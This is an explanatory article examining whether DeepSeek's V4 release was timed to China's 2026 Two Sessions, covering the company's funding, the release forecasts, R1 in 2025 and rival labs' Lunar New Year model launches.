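# The reported timing of DeepSeek V4 for China's Two Sessions in March 2026

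## DeepSeek, its V4 model and China's Two Sessions

DeepSeek V4 is a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 27 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that it would come out in early March, just before the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings in Beijing of China's legislature and its top political advisory body. DeepSeek instead released a preview on 24 April, 51 days after the meetings opened, and the finished version of the larger model, V4-Pro, on 13 August. Before the March date passed, many outlets had already taken the reported timing as a sign of how close the company was to the Chinese state. Whether a release date can be evidence of this depends on what sort of company DeepSeek is, how the meetings work, and what exactly people were claiming about the connection.

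### The company and the wait for V4

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. He had already co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and the fund paid for the new lab. According to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a profile from January, this arrangement spared DeepSeek commercial pressure from venture investors. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in mid-April 2026 that High-Flyer owned DeepSeek and had financed it until then, and that DeepSeek was seeking outside money for the first time. So DeepSeek had taken no capital from the state or any other outside investor when the Two Sessions met in March.

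State money arrived later in the year, and it is easy to assume mistakenly that DeepSeek already had it in March. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June, raising about 50 billion yuan. Some had speculated that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund for the chip industry, would lead the round. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the largest backer was Liang, who put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money. A national AI fund put in about 980 million yuan, less than 2 percent of the total.

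The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan and brought in more state-linked investors, including the telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom. 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the investors' money went into a holding vehicle and carries no votes, and that in the first round, too, only the national AI fund had invested outside a partnership that Liang manages. Based on the figures in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money in a vehicle that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, giving it a stake of roughly 1.3 percent in the company. Liang still held about two thirds.

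DeepSeek publishes its main models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It became well known for two of them, V3, released on 26 December 2024, and R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and DeepSeek said that it could match the top American models with a fraction of the computing power, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model*. Fortune (2026) credits the two models with reviving investors' interest in China's technology sector. Two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late April their shares were 370 and 700 percent above their offer prices, respectively.

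After R1, DeepSeek released a long run of revisions. The release list beside its V4 preview notice includes an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, with some smaller updates in between (DeepSeek, 2026). V4 was to be the real successor to V3, and sixteen months separate the two. Rivals Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas all released strong open models in the first months of 2026. In April, the news agency AFP still described V4 as "nowhere in sight" in *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test China's AI ambitions*, an article published in Hong Kong by The Standard.

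People were also waiting to learn which chips V4 would use. Chinese labs still trained most of their models on chips from the American company Nvidia and depended on its software platform, CUDA. In early April The Information reported that V4 would be able to run on the latest chips from Huawei, whose Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that the choice of chips was a signal of how far China had come towards self-sufficiency in AI. V4 therefore had a political meaning before anyone attached a date to it, and commentators could have called its launch a step towards technological independence in February or July as easily as in March.

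### The two bodies and their calendar

The Two Sessions are separate meetings that overlap by about a week. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, with roughly 2,900 delegates. It passes laws, approves the budget and makes senior appointments. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) advises the government and submits proposals. Its roughly 2,170 members include scholars and entrepreneurs. They attend the NPC's session but, according to China Daily, cannot vote there. In a guide to the 2026 meetings for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, analysts Thomas and Tsering stress that both bodies work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that the room for debate in them has narrowed considerably since Xi Jinping took office in 2012.

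The main event is usually the Government Work Report, which the premier delivers to the NPC. It reviews the past year and sets targets for growth, public spending, employment and inflation in the new one. Most of its content is decided beforehand. The report sets out policies to carry out the priorities that the Party leadership settled at its Central Economic Work Conference the previous December.

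In 2026 the NPC also considered the fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. China has set its medium-term economic policy through such plans since 1953, and each one takes years to prepare. Party leaders draft proposals, which the Party's Central Committee approves at a full meeting, as it did for this plan in October 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, then turns the proposals into a detailed draft, and the NPC votes on it. Thomas and Tsering expected this plan to include initiatives on next-generation AI. They also remark that delegates rarely make meaningful changes to the documents they are given.

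A product launch in the first week of March could therefore hardly have changed either text. Any benefit to the government or DeepSeek had to come from publicity, which the meetings could provide. More than 3,000 journalists had registered to cover them, according to *Press center for China's annual 'two sessions' opens* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. The Financial Times suggested, in PYMNTS's summary, that the occasion could further establish DeepSeek as a national champion in AI. That claim is about attention, and could be true whether or not anyone in government had been told of the launch beforehand.

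The CPPCC met from the afternoon of Wednesday 4 March to the morning of 11 March 2026, as scheduled in Xinhua's *Annual session of CPPCC National Committee* (2026). The NPC opened on the morning of 5 March and closed on the afternoon of 12 March, as Xinhua's *Annual session of China's national legislature* (2026) had announced. Xinhua's *China's national legislature holds closing meeting of annual session* (2026) reported that 2,762 deputies attended the closing meeting and that the NPC approved the work report, the plan and the central budget.

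Some coverage of V4 blurs the two openings. Both PYMNTS and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* refer to "parliamentary" meetings that begin on 4 March. The Two Sessions did begin that day, but with the advisory body, and the parliament opened on 5 March. The slip would have mattered only if V4 had come out on 4 March, the opening day of the Two Sessions but before the premier's report.

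### Lunar New Year and the run of forecasts

Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday, is another possible explanation for the timing, besides the Two Sessions. In 2026 it fell on 17 February, and the public holiday began on the 15th. DeepSeek had risen to fame around the same holiday a year earlier, and its Chinese competitors were now planning launches for the season, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch*, which used a Reuters text.

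The first forecast for V4 pointed to Lunar New Year. On 9 January The Information reported that the model was coming. According to Reuters, whose text appeared in CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026), the report gave a mid-February date. Reuters said it could not verify this and had received no immediate reply from DeepSeek. The CPPCC opens only fifteen days after Lunar New Year, so a launch planned for the holiday but delayed by two weeks for an ordinary technical reason would have coincided with the Two Sessions by chance.

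The Financial Times moved the date to early March. On Monday 2 March, TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week sources say* (2026) repeated the forecast as "this week", which included both opening days. In mid-March, after that week had passed, TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026) pointed to April. On 10 April, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) relayed a Chinese media report that Liang had told his staff to expect the release in late April, which proved correct.

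DeepSeek had not publicly confirmed any of these dates. It gave its first public forecast on 29 June, when it promised the official version for mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid July with new peak time API pricing* (2026). DeepSeek missed that date too. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported the release of the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 31 July without the larger V4-Pro, and DeepSeek (2026) announced V4-Pro's general release two weeks later.

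| Date in 2026 | Forecast or release | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Forecast, 9 January | The Information, via CGTN | No V4 |
| Early March | Forecast, 27 February | Financial Times, via PYMNTS | No V4 |
| April | Forecasts, mid-March and 10 April | TechBriefly, CnTechPost | Correct |
| 24 April | Release of the V4 preview, Pro and Flash | DeepSeek | 51 days after the Two Sessions opened |
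| Mid-July | Forecast, 29 June | DeepSeek, via TechNode | V4-Flash on 31 July, without V4-Pro |
| 13 August | General release of V4-Pro | DeepSeek | About a month after the company's own target |

TechBriefly also reported that a lighter variant, "V4 Lite", had appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March, during the meetings. DeepSeek's list of releases has no such entry, and its first entry for any V4 model is the April preview. If something did appear on the site that day, the company did not treat it as a launch.

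### Three claims about the timing

Talk about V4 and the Two Sessions mixes at least three claims: that the release would coincide with the meetings, that DeepSeek picked the date because of them, and that the state asked for it. Each claim needs different evidence, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the next.

DeepSeek's notices date the V4 release to 24 April, six weeks after the NPC session ended, so it did not coincide with the Two Sessions. Whether the company ever planned an early March release remains open, and only people who knew the schedule could say. The Financial Times cited two, both anonymous. They may have been right about the plan even though the forecast failed, since software is often delayed and DeepSeek later missed a date it had announced itself.

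Showing that DeepSeek chose early March because of the meetings would require evidence of its reason, such as a message from Liang to his staff or an account from an insider who heard the discussion. The next best evidence would be a pattern of DeepSeek launches falling near political events more often than expected by chance. The company's list has 20 notices between July 2024 and November 2026, or about one every six weeks, though some concern apps and pricing features rather than new models. If such notices fell at random, a three-week window around the Two Sessions would contain at least one in roughly four years out of ten. A flagship release such as V3 or V4 near the meetings would be stronger evidence because flagships are much rarer, but there are too few of them to establish a pattern. The list has no notices between 4 and 12 March in either 2025 or 2026.

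Any evidence of motive would also have to be more convincing than the more ordinary explanations. These are the slip from Lunar New Year and the work of adapting the model to Chinese chips, which could have set the schedule by itself.

The claim that the state asked for the date needs the strongest evidence: a document, an official who admits to it, or a source who can say which office made the request and when. Share ownership isn't a substitute for such evidence. The state-linked investors of June and October had no stake in March, and most of them have no vote now. But the lack of a state shareholder doesn't rule out a request, because the Chinese government has other ways to pressure a company. In August 2025 The Information reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips after government pressure on Chinese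 technology companies. Good evidence about the release date would be similar, with several sources describing a decision and the pressure that preceded it. PYMNTS's summary of the Financial Times story cites two sources on a planned launch and mentions no request from any official.

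## DeepSeek R1 and the Two Sessions of 2025

DeepSeek was already a theme of the Two Sessions in 2025, a year before the V4 forecasts, because of R1, which it had released on 20 January, nine days before Lunar New Year and 43 days before the meetings opened. R1 brought DeepSeek fame and then public praise from officials, without a release in the week of the meetings.

In its technical announcement, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. It published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Chinese officials later picked out the low price and the openness.

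### 20 January 2025

According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, DeepSeek released R1 around noon, and Liang then left for a symposium at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) confirms that Premier Li Qiang held the symposium that afternoon to hear opinions on the draft Government Work Report. Nine guests spoke, including bankers, robotics experts and a champion gymnast, and Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models.

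ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* describes the symposium as part of revising the report that Li would deliver at the Two Sessions in March. R1 was released on the same day as the symposium, and Liang could have planned it that way, but there is little evidence that he did. The state broadcaster CCTV, in the text that Geopolitechs translated, listed Liang among the speakers without mentioning R1 or DeepSeek, which would be a strange omission if the launch had been timed for the symposium.

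Li's staff presumably chose the guests before R1 came out, so Liang was more likely invited because of V3, released in December, or DeepSeek's earlier reputation. Official interest in the company therefore began before R1 made it famous, and the public celebration came afterward.

Western commentators mostly looked at a different event, Donald Trump's inauguration as US president on the same day. *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, called the timing an apparently "calculated move" to shake confidence in America's lead in AI. Sheffield's newspaper comment piece, *DeepSeek has blown the AI competition wide open*, said it could not have been a coincidence. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quoted in its publication *The Evening*, called the timing "political in nature" and said China's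 foreign policy aimed to show that American export controls on chips were futile.

Allen describes a real motive, but it is the government's, so it can explain DeepSeek's release date only if the government had some say in that date, which is disputed. Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, thought the date may have been a coincidence. He saw DeepSeek as an outlier in China without strong government connections, and thought state media added the propaganda after the model was out. He also recalled that Western media took nearly a week to notice R1, which means that if anyone timed the release to spoil the inauguration, they failed.

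Moonshot AI, a rival lab in Beijing, released its own reasoning model, K1.5, at about the same time as R1, according to The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding*. If R1 was timed to the inauguration, then K1.5 either was too or came out at that time by chance. A rush to finish work before the long holiday would explain both dates.

### Liang's meeting with Xi

Four weeks later Liang met Xi Jinping at Xi's symposium with private entrepreneurs. It was held on Monday 17 February 2025, and Li Qiang also attended, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025). The first official reports named only some of the guests. A social media account belonging to the state-owned China Media Group then confirmed Liang's attendance, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, and the newsletter Sinocism noted that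 CCTV had shown Xi shaking Liang's hand.

The event was about private business in general, so the handshake was not necessarily a reward for R1, even though the model had by then driven down American technology shares. Six executives spoke, from companies such as Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, and Fortune (2025) lists Liang only among those who attended. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, saw Liang's attendance as showing that the government had made AI a core part of its national strategy. But it also remarks that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public view in 2020, drew the most attention of any guest.

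DeepSeek was not the only AI company with this kind of access. Yan Junjie of MiniMax attended the premier's next symposium in January 2026, ahead of the Two Sessions at which V4 was supposed to appear. According to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, he was only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. If attending the symposium were a sign of a coming launch for the Two Sessions, the launch expected in 2026 would have been MiniMax's.

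### What officials said in March

The 2025 meetings ran from 4 to 11 March, with the NPC opening on the 5th. At the usual press conference the day before the opening, NPC spokesman Lou Qinjian took a question about China's progress in AI. Reuters reported that he called the achievement of DeepSeek's young team "commendable". He praised its open-source approach for spreading AI around the world and contributing "Chinese wisdom" to it. According to China Daily, he said DeepSeek represented the rise of a group of Chinese AI companies whose young and middle-aged staff were becoming the backbone of the country's technological progress.

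On the same day, Liu Shangxi, a CPPCC member and former president of the Chinese Academy of Fiscal Science, said in Global Times' *China's DeepSeek could impact the world* that high costs had once limited AI to large companies, and that DeepSeek was now opening it to smaller ones. In his view, the model was essentially about democratising access to advanced technology.

Others mentioned the company in passing. Newsgd's *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* reports that Wu Qing, China's chief securities regulator, joked that anyone who failed to mention DeepSeek would seem behind the times. He credited it with helping investors to revalue Chinese assets. StratNews Global's *China* describes how a remark by Feng Yuanzheng, a CPPCC member, about writing scripts with DeepSeek spread on social media. Delegates also complained about AI. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi and an NPC deputy, called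 for a law against the abuse of face swapping and voice cloning.

The Government Work Report, which Li delivered on 5 March and the NPC approved on 11 March, promised to support "the extensive application of large-scale AI models". According to gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), this was part of AI Plus, a programme for bringing AI into the rest of the economy, which also included support for smart manufacturing and for devices such as AI-enabled phones and intelligent robots. The annual report had never mentioned large-scale models before. The Newsgd article, a Xinhua feature, described them as "represented by DeepSeek", but the work report's passage on AI names no company.

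It is hard to judge how much of this was due to R1. The Work Report was already in draft on the day R1 came out, and *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* treats its AI passages as a renewed commitment to an existing programme, so R1 did not put AI on the agenda. The article also reports that Chen Changsheng, deputy head of the drafting group, mentioned that global markets were reassessing Chinese assets partly because of AI. R1's success had a good deal to do with that reassessment, so it may well have affected the report's emphasis or wording in the last six weeks of drafting.

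### The launches that did fall in the meetings

DeepSeek released no model during the 2025 meetings, but other Chinese companies did. Zhipu AI, the lab that later listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, released the image generator CogView-4 on Tuesday 4 March. The Korea Times article, republished from the South China Morning Post, attributes such releases to commercial competition from DeepSeek, which had shaken its rivals into responding with open models and new fundraising. Zhipu had just raised money from backers that included the city government of Hangzhou. This made it closer to the state than DeepSeek, at least financially, but its launch on the opening day seems to have caused no political speculation.

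Manus, an agent from the start-up Monica, followed a day later. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user. Global Times' *'Another DeepSeek moment'?* (2025) dates the preview to Wednesday 5 March, the day of the premier's report, while Cheng (2025), in *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*, gives Thursday. Wednesday is more likely, since the newsletter Lingua Sinica found that a video of Manus had already gone viral in China on the 5th.

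State television did not feature Manus until about two weeks after its launch. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Developer Manus Gains Support of Chinese Government*, citing Reuters, took the broadcast as a signal of government support. Like R1, Manus succeeded first and received official attention later. If officials had planned to showcase Manus at the Two Sessions, the broadcast would have had to air two weeks earlier.

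Alibaba released its reasoning model QwQ-32B on Thursday 6 March. The model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a twentieth as many as R1, and Alibaba presented it as R1's equal. Pan and Goh, writing for Reuters, observed that the announcement came a day after the government had promised more support for AI, but they did not suggest that Alibaba had waited for the promise. The company's own announcement, Alibaba (2025), discusses benchmarks and training methods and does not mention the meetings.

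The hour of the release also suggests that politics did not drive the timing. Pandaily's *Alibaba Releases and Open-Sources QwQ-32B Reasoning Model, Challenging Deepseek R1* gives it as 3 a.m. in Beijing, which is late morning in California. Alibaba's AI unit also announced the model on X, which China blocks. Both choices suit foreign developers much better than delegates to the Two Sessions.

At least one notable Chinese launch took place on each of the first three days of the 2025 meetings, and the reports on them contain no evidence that the dates were set for political reasons. With this many labs competing, a launch during the Two Sessions is close to certain in any year.

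### DeepSeek's own release dates

The overlap should be rarer for a single company, and DeepSeek's public list of releases allows an estimate. Up to the end of 2025, the list has 14 entries, dated from 25 July 2024 to 1 December 2025, a span of 494 days. The 2025 meetings took up eight of those days. If the entries fell at random, the expected number during the meetings would be 14 × 8 / 494, or about 0.23.

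DeepSeek released no models during the eight days of the 2025 Two Sessions. The nearest releases were R1, in January, and an updated V3 on 25 March, two weeks after the NPC closed. At DeepSeek's rate of releases, chance alone would leave those eight days empty about 80 percent of the time, so the gap does not show whether DeepSeek avoided the meetings or was indifferent to them. A single release during the meetings would also have proved little, because chance would produce at least one in about one year out of five. It would take about thirteen years of meetings without a release for the gap to start to look deliberate by the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance.

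Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek’s progress shows rise of China’s AI companies, says official* (2025), a Reuters story from the day of Lou's press conference, mentions that DeepSeek was speeding up the launch of R1's successor. The company launched nothing that week, even though the political establishment was talking about it. It may not have cared about the occasion, or the model may not have been ready.

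Holidays look more promising as an explanation. Five of the 14 entries came within nine days before a Chinese public holiday or festival:

| Release | Date | Holiday that followed | Days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | New Year's Day | 6 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Lunar New Year | 9 |
| R1-0528, an updated R1 | 28 May 2025 | Dragon Boat Festival | 3 |
| Update to V3.1 | 22 September 2025 | National Day | 9 |
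| V3.2-Exp, an experimental version | 29 September 2025 | National Day | 2 |

China had eight public holiday periods in those 494 days. The nine days before each add up to 72 days, in which about two entries would be expected by chance, so five is a lot. But the nine-day window was chosen to fit R1. With a one-week window, 1.6 entries would be expected and there were three, which is unremarkable. The result also depends on which country's holidays are counted. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, noticed that V3 and V3.2 had both come out around major American holidays, Christmas and Thanksgiving.

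The list is also incomplete. It omits Janus-Pro, an image model that DeepSeek released on 28 January 2025, the eve of Lunar New Year, according to a Lianhe Zaobao report reproduced in *从OpenAI排拒中国用户,到Deepseek的绝地反攻*. It also omits a mathematical model from 30 April, the day before the Labour Day holiday. Both would strengthen the holiday pattern. Another omission could support a political pattern instead: DeepSeek announced on 21 February 2025 that it would publish some of its code from the following week, the last full week before the Two Sessions.

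The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* reported that DeepSeek's competitors launched models in February 2026 partly to avoid being caught off guard over the holiday again.

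## The Lunar New Year launches of February 2026

DeepSeek's rivals were bracing for the launch of V4, which The Information had forecast on 9 January. Its report cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan, who expected the release within weeks. They said that DeepSeek's staff had tested the model on the company's own benchmarks, and that it wrote code better than Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. According to CGTN, the report also described a breakthrough in V4's handling of very long coding prompts, which would help developers who want a model to work on a large project at once.

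According to Digital Today, The Information wrote that DeepSeek planned the release for around Lunar New Year but that the schedule could change. The Reuters text on CGTN gives the mid-February date without this caveat. Harici's *Chinese tech rivals ready second wave of AI models* (2026) reported just before the holiday that DeepSeek had not announced a date or responded to a request for comment. Alibaba and ByteDance were equally silent about their next models, and both released them within days, so DeepSeek's silence did not indicate whether a release was near.

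V4 did not appear, but four other prominent Chinese models did:

| Model | Company | Purpose | Release in 2026 | Days before Lunar New Year | Days before the Two Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | Coding and long agent tasks | 11 February | 6 | 21 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Video with sound | 12 February | 5 | 20 |
| Doubao 2.0 | ByteDance | General use and agent tasks | 14 February | 3 | 18 |
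| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | General use, including images and video | 16 February | 1 | 16 |

### Seedance 2.0

Seedance 2.0 drew the most attention of the four. Its official launch date is 12 February, the date on ByteDance's announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). Some sources give earlier dates because ByteDance let people in by stages. Trivium China's *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) describes a quiet release to a limited group over the weekend of 7 and 8 February, and Asia Society's *China 5* gives 7 February as the launch date. Others give 10 February, which may come from news stories published that day, such as Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026).

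The identifier that developers use to call the model ends in 260128, apparently a date stamp for 28 January. If so, ByteDance had a version of Seedance two weeks before the launch and some freedom to choose when to release it.

Seedance generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds with matching sound. A user can describe the scene in words and supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio recordings. The model can then take, for example, a character's face from a photograph, the camera movement from a film clip and the rhythm from a piece of music. It can cut between several shots within one clip while keeping the characters recognisable, and it can edit or extend existing footage.

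*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical paper, reports the model's scores on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous clips and vote for the better one. On 8 April Seedance had 1450 points for video made from text, 79 more than the next model, Google's Veo 3.1. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means viewers would pick Seedance over Veo about 61 percent of the time. For video made from a starting image, its lead was 29 points, or about 54 percent. Seedance was clearly ahead, but these margins hardly support the view of an American developer, quoted by Asia Society, that Chinese video models were "two full generations ahead" of what Americans could publicly use.

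ByteDance also ranked Seedance first in every category of its own test, which is weaker evidence. The company admits that the model occasionally produces distorted sound and has trouble with written text and with keeping several characters consistent.

Clips from the limited release spread before most people could use the model. According to ProPakistani, the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted one on X on 11 February, the day before the official launch, and said he made it with a two-line prompt. It showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, and had more than 1.2 million views when TheWrap published *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*. Another user made a two-minute science fiction film for 330.6 yuan, about $45. Investors noticed too, and some Chinese AI stocks rose by as much as 20 percent.

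Scarcity may have helped Seedance 2.0 go viral. Jiemian's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access* describes people abroad trying to access a tool that ByteDance offered only in China, and sellers who supplied them with registered accounts and credits.

The first trouble came from within China, where the technology blogger Pan Tianhong uploaded a photograph of his face, with no recording, and Seedance produced a voice close to his own. This suggested that ByteDance had trained the model on material that included him. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) reports that the company then suspended certain voice features, while the Asia Society says it stopped people from uploading real faces.

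### The studios' complaints

On the day of the launch, Charles Rivkin, head of the trade association of the major American studios, complained in a statement that Seedance had used American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day (Motion Picture Association, 2026). He blamed ByteDance for launching it without meaningful safeguards.

Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on Friday 13 February. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Disney's lawyer accused ByteDance of supplying the service with "a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters", and attached examples of videos with Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. Disney complained that ByteDance had trained the model on Disney's films without paying and that the model reproduced its characters for anyone who asked, and a filter on what users can generate would address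 only the second complaint.

ByteDance offered something like a filter. By 16 February, after Paramount Skydance had also sent it a letter, the company was promising safeguards against copies of famous characters and fake videos of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). It did not explain which changes it would make, according to the European Commission's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash film studio industry over AI-generated clips* (2026).

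The studios were not satisfied. Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures also wrote to ByteDance, and on 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent a cease-and-desist letter on behalf of its members. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that this was the association's first such letter to a major AI company. The association wanted ByteDance to confirm specific steps in writing by 27 February. According to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026), it also blamed the infringement on the way ByteDance had trained and released the model rather than on users.

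Disney had already licensed characters to OpenAI for its video platform Sora the year before and agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. When ByteDance later added Seedance to its editing app CapCut, it blocked input images that contained real faces or copyrighted characters, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July, with clips of up to 30 seconds.

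### Doubao 2.0, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5

ByteDance's second release was an upgrade of the model behind Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. ChinaTalk dates it to 13 February, but ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) gives Saturday the 14th, the last day before the public holiday. The family consists of three general models of different sizes and one for coding, all meant for long agent tasks. ByteDance said they performed about as well as other leading models at roughly a tenth of the price per token.

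Two days after its launch, Doubao 2.0 ranked sixth for text and third for images on Arena. ByteDance conceded that the best foreign models were still ahead on some difficult tests. Doubao's bigger advantage was its audience of 155 million weekly users, compared with 81.6 million for second-placed DeepSeek, according to the Jakarta Post's *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for agent era* (2026).

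Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve. The first model in the series has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them at each step, which makes it cheaper to run. Alibaba (2026) claims that it matches the company's Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. The new model accepts text, images and up to two hours of video, and supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in the previous series.

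Qwen 3.5 caused less of a stir than Seedance, perhaps because developers were expecting it. In early February, its makers had put supporting code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which usually means that a launch is close. In *Qwen3.5*, a note from the day after the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) focuses mostly on efficiency, but also points out that Alibaba published the weights of only one of the two models it launched.

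Sources disagree on when Zhipu released GLM-5. The Express Tribune reports Wednesday 11 February, while Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) reports an official release on Thursday. Zhipu's own page for the model, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives no release date. Wednesday looks right, since Willison (2026), in *GLM-5*, dated his own trial of the model to the 11th.

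GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor. Zhipu built it for programming and long-running tasks, and published it under the permissive MIT licence. In a simulation where a model runs a vending machine business for a year, GLM-5 ended with $4,432, the best result of any open model. To make long texts cheaper to process, Zhipu used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique developed by DeepSeek, which launched nothing itself during the launch season.

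*Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Zhipu's shares closed 29 percent higher on 12 February as investors welcomed GLM-5. Developers had already taken to the model without knowing what it was. Zhipu confirmed that it was behind "Pony Alpha", an anonymous model that earlier that week had led the popularity ranking on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

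### DeepSeek's longer context window

In the week before the holiday, DeepSeek raised its chatbot's context window from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. The context window is the amount of text the chatbot can take in for a single task, and the larger one let it read a long book in one go.

As of 18 February, the day after Lunar New Year, ChinaTalk had seen nothing official from DeepSeek. Users had noticed that the chatbot's style had changed and that it mentioned the million-token window when asked who it was. ChinaTalk thought this could be a public test of V4. A chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence, but the Reuters text in The Express Tribune reports the same upgrade, and a longer window fits The Information's claim about long coding prompts.

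If the suspicion was correct, DeepSeek had some version of V4 running in mid-February and chose not to launch it. In that case, The Information's sources were probably right about the plan, and the model was not good enough yet or not ready to run at scale. DeepSeek could also wait because it had no outside investors yet, whereas Alibaba's shareholders, as Harici points out, want a return on its AI spending.

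### The holiday as a deadline

The four launches were part of a larger group. The Express Tribune listed eight products that seven companies launched between Tuesday 10 and Friday 13 February. Besides GLM-5 and Seedance 2.0, the list included a small model from Tencent for phones, a coding model from MiniMax, and Spark X2, which the speech recognition company iFlytek had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

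ChinaTalk says Chinese technology companies treat the New Year as a product-launch deadline. Staff are about to leave for the break, so anything unfinished has to wait, and customers will soon be at home with time to look at their phones. The Asia Society calls the holiday the most valuable time for these companies to turn an AI app into a habit, since hundreds of millions of people spend it chatting, paying and shopping online.

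The companies' promotional spending reflected this view. Alibaba reportedly committed 3 billion yuan to promoting its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion to its Yuanbao chatbot and Baidu 500 million to its own chatbot. Alibaba gave out coupons for shopping through the chatbot and counted more than 120 million orders in six days. If its whole budget had gone on those orders, each would have cost about 25 yuan. A company spending that much to attract new users has an obvious reason to give them its best model at the same time.

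This explains Doubao 2.0 and Seedance better than GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model for running software projects, which few people want to do while on holiday with their families. For Zhipu and MiniMax, which were both selling coding models, fear of V4 is a better explanation. V4 was rumoured to be especially good at coding, and DeepSeek's success the previous winter had shown how completely one release could dominate the news. Both companies had also just listed their shares in Hong Kong. On 13 February, two days after releasing GLM-5, Zhipu disclosed plans for a second listing in Shanghai, so it had good reason to launch before V4 could make its model look outdated.

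Journalists and analysts inferred that the companies were hurrying because of DeepSeek, though the companies did not say so. This explanation fits the dates well and does not require them to have coordinated, since each could have acted on the same forecast and calendar.

### The launches as a national display

Some observers saw the launches in terms of national strength. Global Times, a Communist Party-backed newspaper, called Seedance a "Sputnik" moment that surpassed even R1, according to ChinaTalk. Jiemian quotes Chinese commentators who described foreigners' rush to try it as "reverse export". For Washington, the worry was about culture. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) discusses how Chinese video models could weaken the influence the United States exerts through Hollywood.

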